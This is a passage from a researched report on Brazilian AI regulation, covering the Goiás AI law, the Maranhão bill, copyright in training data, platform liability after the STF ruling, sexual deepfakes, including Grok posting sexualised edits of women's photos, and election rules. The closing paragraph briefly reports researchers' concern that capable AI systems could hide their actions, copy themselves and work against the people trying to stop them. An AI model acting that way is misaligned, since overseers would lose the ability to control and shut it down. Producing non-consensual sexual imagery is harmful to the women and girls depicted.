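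The preference for open models was tested in June 2026, when the state announced up to 20,000 licences for Gemini, Google's closed AI model. *Goiás será o primeiro estado do Brasil a oferecer inteligência artificial Gemini* (Ariadne, 2026) describes a gradual rollout that starts with 500 licences. Officials would use Gemini to search the official gazette, draft opinions, analyse consumer complaints and support public purchasing. According to the state government, Google may not train its public models on the data that officials enter.

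A closed model is lawful if the state justified the choice and the council examined it first. Ariadne's article mentions neither step. The state may still have taken both, but it needs to explain publicly why it set aside the preference for open models in such a large purchase. Without an explanation, companies developing open alternatives cannot tell what they would have to improve to win the next contract.

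Paulo (2026), in *Com foco na IA, governo de Goiás anuncia investimento*, reported that the state is also investing 78 million reais to expand the university's AI centre by 2031, including 40 million for an AI data centre and a laboratory for autonomous vehicles. The investment matters because many of the law's programmes are optional. Under the law, the government "may" finance start-ups, share computing power or cut taxes.

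The law has also entered the federal debate. In *Informação Técnica*, Carneiro and Fernandes summarise a seminar that the Chamber's AI committee held in Goiânia, the state capital, in November 2025. Eliomar Araújo de Lima, a coordinator of the university's AI centre, praised Goiás as a pioneer and said the federal bill "protects well, but innovates little". He wanted a shorter law and objective criteria for risk, such as a technology's maturity. His centre benefits from the state's programme, so his support is weaker evidence than an independent evaluation would be.

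### The Maranhão bill

On 20 May 2025, a day after Caiado signed the Goiás AI law, the state deputy Carlos Lula introduced a similar bill in Maranhão, in Brazil's north-east. The justification in Assembleia Legislativa do Maranhão's *Projeto de Lei* (2025) cites Goiás as a reference but denies reproducing its law. Much of the wording is still the same or nearly the same, including the open-model preference in Article 4, the freedom for companies in Article 6 and even the special role for biomethane.

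Lula adapted the Goiás law much as the Senate had adapted the European one, changing some important parts. His bill drops the ban on presuming risk, adds race, colour, origin, disability and socioeconomic condition to the forbidden grounds of discrimination, and gives more attention to poorer regions and public health. It creates no ethics council because Lula chose not to set up new administrative bodies through a deputy's bill.

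### Energy, computing power and sovereignty

Lemos had explained the economic thinking behind such a law to senators in September 2024. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he argued that Brazil could grow rich by selling renewable power to AI data centres. He also suggested selling renewable energy certificates abroad and investing in green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity. He wanted the AI bill to cover this opportunity.

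He supported the idea with two figures, saying that Brazil was the only country with 93.1% clean energy and that data centres would use 4.5% of the planet's energy in the coming years. Both claims need correcting, mainly because he said "energy" when the figures are for electricity.

The first figure matches the renewable share of Brazilian power generation that CCEE, the electricity market operator, reported for 2023. EPE, the federal energy-planning company, also counts power that companies generate for themselves, and put the share at 89.2%. For all energy, including fuel for cars, lorries and factories, EPE's figure was only 49.1%. In 2024 the shares were 88.2% for electricity and 50% for all energy. Norway, Iceland and Paraguay get nearly all their electricity from renewable sources, so Brazil's position is exceptional only among large economies.

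The 4.5% matches a 2024 forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis for the share of electricity in 2030. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use just under 3% in 2030. Since electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy that consumers use, even 4.5% of it would be less than 1% of the total.

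Brazil still has an advantage on the corrected figures, because data centres run on electricity and Brazil's is unusually clean. Selling certificates is less promising. A certificate records that a plant generated a unit of renewable power. Under the main corporate accounting standard, companies should buy certificates in the market where they consume the electricity, so a data centre in Virginia could not properly offset its consumption with Brazilian ones. Brazil would have to attract the data centres themselves, and its gain would depend on the tax breaks it gave them and whether they paid for new power plants and lines.

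Lemos's second proposal was for Brazil to join other countries in buying the inputs needed to train AI models, as it already does with vaccines. He presented this as a way to gain autonomy and sovereignty. He did not name partners, but the idea suits the developing countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia, many of which buy too little computing equipment to bargain alone.

Vaccines show both how this could work and how it could fail. Since the late 1970s, a fund of the Pan American Health Organization has combined orders from countries across the Americas to get lower prices. But during the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries bought much of the early supply before the international scheme COVAX could. AI chips are closer to the second case. Few companies make the best ones, the United States restricts their export, and buyers must replace them within a few years. A consortium might do better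 by renting computing time or sharing a data centre, but its members would have to agree on where to put the centre and who could use it first.

Finally, Lemos called for local capacity, meaning AI that Brazilian industry, farms and other sectors develop and use themselves. This is in tension with the plan to sell power. A foreign company could train its models in Goiás on Brazilian electricity while Brazil gets some rent, some taxes and few jobs, much as Bioni and colleagues fear. The law's best protections against that outcome are the state computing centre and the preference for open models, provided Goiás builds the centre and respects the preference.

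### Paying for training data

Developers train AI models on huge collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. The federal bill would require them to disclose which protected works they used and would let rightsholders refuse permission. Commercial developers would have to pay for the works, and the amount would depend partly on the developer's size. According to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), the bill allows free use for research, journalism and education, provided the source is legitimate, the purpose is not commercial and the use does not harm authors.

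The singers Marina Sena, Paula Fernandes and Otto were among the artists who attended the Senate vote to press for copyright protection. The artists argue that they should be paid because companies build commercial products from their work, and those products can compete with them for listeners and commissions. A legal right to payment would also help musicians and writers who cannot negotiate alone with a large technology company.

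Technology companies reply that the rules are unworkable. At the Goiânia seminar, Rodolfo Fücher, vice-president of the software association ABES, argued that no developer can list and license every item in its training data. Gabriela Farina of OpenAI warned that the text could hold back the training of Brazilian models. Joel Matos, from an industry-linked institute, pointed to Creative Commons and open-source licences as existing ways to mark what others may use.

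The lawyer Luis Fernando Prado had told the Senate committee that equally strict rules might have prevented search engines from developing. But a search engine sends readers to the original page, whereas an AI model can answer without sending them to a source. The objection about listing every work is stronger, though collective licences could reduce the problem, as they already do for music on the radio. The effect on Brazilian developers would depend heavily on whether the duty to pay also applied to models that foreign companies train abroad and sell in Brazil. If it did not, local companies would bear a cost that their foreign competitors avoided.

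Lemos spoke at the same hearing as Prado but did not discuss copyright in his presentation. The Goiás law has no rules on copyright, and only Congress may make them. Neither the presentation nor the law shows whether he thinks developers should pay for training data. His work for Creative Commons doesn't show this either, since authors choose to adopt its licences, while the bill concerns authors who have not done so.

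## Platform liability, deepfakes and the risks of advanced AI

Lemos presents the Marco Civil as a model for a Brazilian AI law, and in September 2024 he told senators that it was still the basis of Brazil's technology regulation. Nine months later, the Supreme Federal Court (STF) found Article 19, the Marco Civil's best-known rule on platforms, partly unconstitutional. The decision matters for AI because deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people) do much of their harm once someone posts them on a platform.

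### Why the Marco Civil required a court order

Under Article 19, a platform owed damages for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove that post. The drafters chose this rule to keep companies from deleting every post that drew a complaint. Platforms could still remove posts under their own rules.

CGI.br's *Nota pública reconhecendo a importância do disposto no art. 19* defends Article 19's original wording as a safeguard against censorship and a support for democratic access to the internet. ITS Rio's *Vozes da Regulação* (2023) is a transcript of the STF's public hearing that March. One speaker, who had coordinated a statistical study of the law's effects, said Article 19 was partly meant to slow the growth in lawsuits, speed up trials and make people specify what they wanted removed.

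Article 21 makes an exception for private nude or sexual images shared without the consent of the people in them. A platform can be liable without a court order if a person in the images notifies it and it does not act diligently to remove them. Such images spread quickly and the damage is hard to undo. Moderators can also recognise a nude picture more easily than they can judge whether an accusation of corruption is true.

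### The case for changing it

The STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* (2025) summarises the two appeals on which the court ruled. In one, somebody had created a fake Facebook profile in the name of a person who had no account, and used it to insult people. The victim reported the profile through Facebook's tool, but the company removed it only after a court order. In the other, members of a group on Orkut, Google's former social network, called a teacher "ugly" and "unbearable". Orkut refused her request to delete the group because it saw no breach of the law or of its own rules.

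The fake profile shows why many people wanted a change. Because Facebook had obeyed the judge's order, under Article 19 it owed the victim no damages for ignoring the earlier complaint. Itabira Online reported during the trial that the two rapporteurs, Dias Toffoli and Luiz Fux, argued that Article 19 gave platforms undue immunity. In a journal article on the ruling, Cortez and Pilati stress that content spreads faster than courts can respond.

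The Orkut group is a harder case. Its members were cruel, but if platforms had to pay for every insult they left online, they would also delete a good deal of fair criticism. André Mendonça, one of the three judges in the minority, held that platforms are not responsible for how their users exercise free speech.

### What the STF decided

On 26 June 2025, the court voted eight to three to keep Article 19 for some content and replace it for the rest until Congress passes a new law.

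| Content or service | When the platform can be liable |
|---|---|
| Crimes and unlawful acts in general, and accounts reported as fake | After a notice, if it does not remove the content |
| Crimes against honour, such as defamation | Only after it disobeys a court order |
| Copies of a post that a court has already found offensive | Social networks must remove them after a notice, without a new court order |
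| Paid advertisements, boosted posts and artificial distribution by bots | Even without a notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently and in reasonable time |
| Listed grave crimes, including terrorism, incitement to suicide, attacks on democracy, hate speech, crimes against women, child sexual abuse and human trafficking | If it fails systemically to prevent or remove such content |
| Email, closed video or voice meetings, and private messages | Only after it disobeys a court order |
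| Online marketplaces | Under the consumer code |

A "systemic failure" means that a platform lacks adequate measures against the listed crimes. Missing one terrorist video does not prove such a failure, but the platform can still be liable for that video if it ignores a notice. The court ruled out strict liability, so liability depends on the platform's fault, which the court presumes for advertisements and bots. Platforms must set up a complaints system, give users a way to contest removals, publish yearly reports and keep a representative in Brazil.

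For most unlawful content, the court thus returned to something close to the notice rule in the April 2010 draft. This revives the old fear that platforms will remove too much. If a platform deletes a post as one of the listed grave crimes, it owes the author no damages, even if a judge later orders the post restored. The platform therefore risks having to pay only if it keeps a doubtful post.

The judges reduced this problem a year later, when they decided appeals for clarification of the ruling. Agência Brasil's *Supreme Court confirms online platforms can be held liable for user-generated content* (2026) dates the final text to 17 June 2026. A platform is now not liable under the general notice rule if it examines a complaint carefully and can show reasonable doubt that the content is unlawful. STF's *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, which sets out the revised terms, also lets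 platforms and authors ask a judge to block the removal of content in the grave category. Civil claims over honour now need a court order too, so the teacher's case would probably fall under Article 19 even if the insults were not a crime.

Platforms are now also jointly liable with the person who posted the content, so a victim can seek the whole sum from the platform. The court made the new rules effective from 5 August 2025. It gave companies 60 days from the publication of its 2026 decision, until mid-August 2026 at the earliest, to introduce their measures against grave crimes.

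Before the STF extended Article 21 of the old law, Lemos told the Senate that its notice rule for sexual images was very effective. His praise does not commit him to supporting the same rule for fraud, threats or fake accounts, where a moderator often needs facts that only the parties know. His tie to Meta through the Oversight Board is relevant because Meta owns Facebook, the company in the fake-profile case.

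### Does existing law cover sexual deepfakes?

At the end of the hearing on 4 September 2024, a senator read out a question from a woman in São Paulo, who asked how Brazil would prevent the sexual deepfakes that were harming women in South Korea. Lemos chose to answer. He mentioned Brazilian schoolchildren who had made humiliating images of classmates, but said that the Marco Civil had fortunately dealt with the problem. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he said that platforms must immediately remove sexual images shared without consent, whether AI-generated or filmed. He advised victims to go to the police, preferably to a station that specialises in cybercrime.

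The wording of Article 21 gives him less support than he suggested. It protects the "participants" in private scenes of nudity or sex, and a girl whose classmate pastes her face onto another body has not taken part in one. A judge could still apply the article, since the humiliation is much the same and the law sets no condition on how the image was made, but this is open to dispute. The platform's duty to remove the image also starts only when the victim or a legal representative sends a notice, and it requires diligent removal within the service's technical limits, which may be slower than "immediately".

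Criminal law supported Lemos's case more than the Marco Civil did. Since 2018 the penal code has made it a crime to create a montage that puts a person into a nude or sexual scene. The children's statute criminalizes faked sexual images of minors. In April 2025 Congress raised the penalty for psychological violence against women by half when the offender uses AI.

The STF then closed most of the gap in platform liability. Platforms must now remove a sexual deepfake made without consent as unlawful content after a notice, however "participant" in the original article is read. The duty is stronger for sexual deepfakes of children because the court's list of grave offences includes the crime of faking such images, along with psychological violence against women. Lemos's answer is therefore closer to the law now than when he gave it.

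These rules still apply mainly after someone has made the image. In 2025 the federal government's digital policy secretariat (Secretaria de Políticas Digitais) set up a working group on deepfakes, whose members included Laura Schertel Mendes, the rapporteur of the Commission of Jurists. The secretariat's *Relatório Grupo de Trabalho Deepfakes* concludes that Brazilian law puts no preventive duty on developers of generative AI to protect women and girls. Someone can take an innocent photograph from a social network and put it through a "nudification" app, and the victim can act against the image only once she learns it exists.

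The group's main example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users replied to photographs of women and girls by asking Grok to edit the photos to show them in bikinis, often in sexual poses, and Grok posted the images publicly. On 20 January 2026, the data protection authority, federal prosecutors and the consumer protection secretariat recommended that X prevent such images. So existing authorities could respond without an AI law, but only after the trend had spread.

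Articles 19 and 21 of the Marco Civil, which was written before tools like Grok existed, cover content from third parties. It is also unclear whether they apply to images that a platform's own model generates at a user's request. If a court decides that such an image comes from the company, the company could be liable under ordinary civil law from the moment of publication, without any notice or court order.

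At the same hearing, the lawyer Luis Fernando Prado told the senators that the AI bill would not stop deepfakes, because the law already forbade them and people made them anyway. He preferred rules against specific harmful uses to a general law on the technology. The working group agrees with part of his criticism, since it found no specific provision on deepfakes in the text the Senate passed, but it wants the Chamber to add some. The bill's ban on tools for producing child sexual abuse material already covers part of the problem, so the additions would matter most for adults.

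One of the group's proposals would let an AI system generate sexual deepfakes only if it identified the user and the user declared that the woman shown had consented. The declaration alone would do little, because a person willing to make such an image without consent would also be willing to lie about it. Identification would deter more people, since the police could trace them. It would not work for models that people download and run on their own computers, so victims would still need platforms to remove the images quickly.

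### Did the election rules buy time?

Lemos had argued in April 2024 that Congress could take its time over a general AI law because the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) had already dealt with deepfakes in that year's elections. The court's rules, adopted on 27 February 2024, required campaigns to label content made or altered with AI. They also banned campaigns from using deepfakes to help or harm a candidate, even with the consent of the person shown. A candidate who broke this ban could lose the right to run or, if elected, the seat. The rules also banned chatbots that posed as a candidate in conversation with voters.

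The TSE's rules also changed platform liability, though this drew less attention. During the campaign, platforms became liable if they failed to immediately remove certain content, including attacks on democracy, hate speech and AI-made content that broke the court's rules. The rules that Lemos credited with giving Congress time had thus moved away from Article 19 more than a year before the STF did. The STF left them in force, since both versions of its ruling make an exception for electoral law and the TSE's rules.

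Sexual deepfakes still appeared in the 2024 municipal campaign despite the ban. Fake nude images used the faces of women including Tabata Amaral, a candidate for mayor of São Paulo. The federal working group, citing monitoring of the first round by the research groups Aláfia Lab and Data Privacy Brasil, notes that several such cases became widely known in Brazil. A penalty aimed at candidates deters campaigns because they could lose a seat, but it does little to stop an anonymous person with a free app. The ban may still have had some effect, since official campaigns might have used many more deepfakes without it, but there is no way to observe the same election without the ban.

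In March the TSE tightened the rules for the 2026 general elections. It banned new AI-made content showing candidates in the period from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, when a victim would have little time to reply. It also barred AI systems from recommending candidates to voters and banned sexual montages of women running for office.

The revision supports Lemos on one point, because the TSE could update its rules while the AI bill was still waiting in the Chamber. Senator Marcos Pontes, who wanted a lean AI law, also relied on the TSE to deal with AI in elections. But the TSE's powers are limited to elections. Its rules could not help a girl whose classmates circulated a fake nude image in a school group, or a worker rejected by a hiring system. The rules allowed more time to deal with electoral matters, but the other risks that the bill addresses remained.

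### Oversight Board cases from Brazil

Lemos also deals with platform rules as a member of the Oversight Board, which judges Meta's decisions by the company's own standards and by international human rights principles. A panel of five members examines each case, and a majority of the whole board must approve the result. The board does not name the panel's members, so readers cannot tell from a published decision whether Lemos was one of them or how he voted.

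One of the Oversight Board's earliest cases came from Brazil. In October 2020 a woman posted pictures on Instagram to teach others the symptoms of breast cancer, and an automated system removed the post because some of the pictures showed nipples. Meta's rules expressly allowed such images for health education. The company restored the post after the board took up the case, then argued that nothing was left to decide. In January 2021 the board ruled against the removal. It told the company to improve its automatic detection, to tell users when a machine had removed their posts, and to let them appeal to a human in some cases.

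Another Brazilian case involved a deepfake Facebook video that imitated the voice of Ronaldo Nazário, the retired footballer, to promote an online game. A user reported it, but Meta did not send the complaint to a human reviewer, and the video received more than 600,000 views. In June 2025 the board ruled that Meta should have removed the video as a scam. The board also found that Meta was probably leaving much similar material online, because the staff who review most posts lacked the authority to enforce the ban on impersonating famous people.

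The cancer post shows how an automated system can remove lawful speech when it acts before human review, and the STF's duty to prevent grave crimes will lead platforms to rely on such systems more. The footballer's video shows the opposite problem, in which a company ignores a valid complaint. Under the STF ruling, Meta could be liable in Brazil for leaving up an unlawful post like this after being notified. If the scammers had paid to boost it, Meta would have to prove that it had acted diligently, even if nobody had complained.

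### Jobs, economic power and control

Lemos also warned the senators in September 2024 of economic dangers larger than deepfakes, including that AI could concentrate economic power to a degree never seen before. The STF's ruling may add to that concentration because it holds a platform's precautions against grave crimes to the highest level of safety that current technology allows for its type of activity. Meta and Google can pay for large moderation teams and their own detection systems, but a small Brazilian network may have to buy such services from a bigger competitor. The burden on small networks will depend largely on whether judges take "type of activity" to include a company's size.

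Lemos's main remedy for AI's effects on work was training. When a member of the public asked whether AI would replace workers, Christina Aires, a lawyer for the national confederation of industry, similarly said that training is the best protection, and repeated the saying that people who can use AI will replace those who cannot. Training is a reasonable plan for an accountant whose software changes, but it offers less to call-centre staff if a company needs far fewer of them, however well trained they are.

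The Goiás law requires an off switch for autonomous agents in its sandbox, which is useful when an agent makes wrong payments or deletes files. Some researchers worry that much more capable systems could hide what they are doing, copy themselves elsewhere or work against the people trying to stop them. An off switch alone does not solve that problem, and a state law cannot bind companies that train such systems abroad. Lemos's 2024 column and testimony were about a bill for everyday uses of AI, so they are weak evidence of how he judges that danger.
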